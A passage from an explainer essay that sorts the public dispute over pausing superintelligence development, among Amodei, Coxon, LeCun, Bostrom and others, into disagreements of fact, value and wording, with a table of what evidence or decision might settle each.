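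A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be necessary. Aircraft certification, for example, makes it hard to compete with Boeing, but few passengers would want to abolish certification.

### Facts, values and the word "gamble"

Some of these disagreements would end if people had better evidence, and others wouldn't.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
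| Can companies build superintelligence soon? | Fact | Whether AI's progress on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended work |
| Would a year or two of extra research make it safe? | Fact | A safety argument that independent experts try and fail to break |
| Would rivals and other countries stop too? | Fact | A serious offer, with a way to verify that everyone complies |
| How much risk are AI's benefits worth? | Value | No measurement could settle it |
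| May a company or one government decide for everybody? | Value | A political decision that most people accept as legitimate |
| Is it a gamble if skill can change the odds? | Word | Agreeing on a definition |

paddo argues that because Amodei accepts the danger and keeps building, his dispute with Coxon was never about the facts and comes down to who should be in control. That is only half right. Coxon does think companies shouldn't make this decision, and Amodei has so far set Anthropic's pace himself. But they also disagree about whether a ban on improving models could work, which is a question of fact. If Amodei became convinced that China would honour a treaty, he would lose one of his main reasons for opposing a pause.

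Amodei and Coxon also mean different things by a gamble. When Amodei denies that building AI is like rolling dice, he means that the odds aren't fixed. Coxon objects that companies are staking other people's lives on an outcome nobody could reverse, which would be true whether or not skill affected the result. A good poker player can improve his odds, but he is still gambling, and his skill doesn't entitle him to bet someone else's savings.

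LeCun disagrees with Coxon almost entirely about facts. Someone who believes that current methods can't lead to superintelligence has no reason to think that anyone's life is at risk, and could still fully accept the consent argument. Bostrom disagrees mostly about values, since his comparison with risky surgery gives great weight to the deaths that superintelligence might prevent.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. His position rightly depends on whether that is true, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find out in time.
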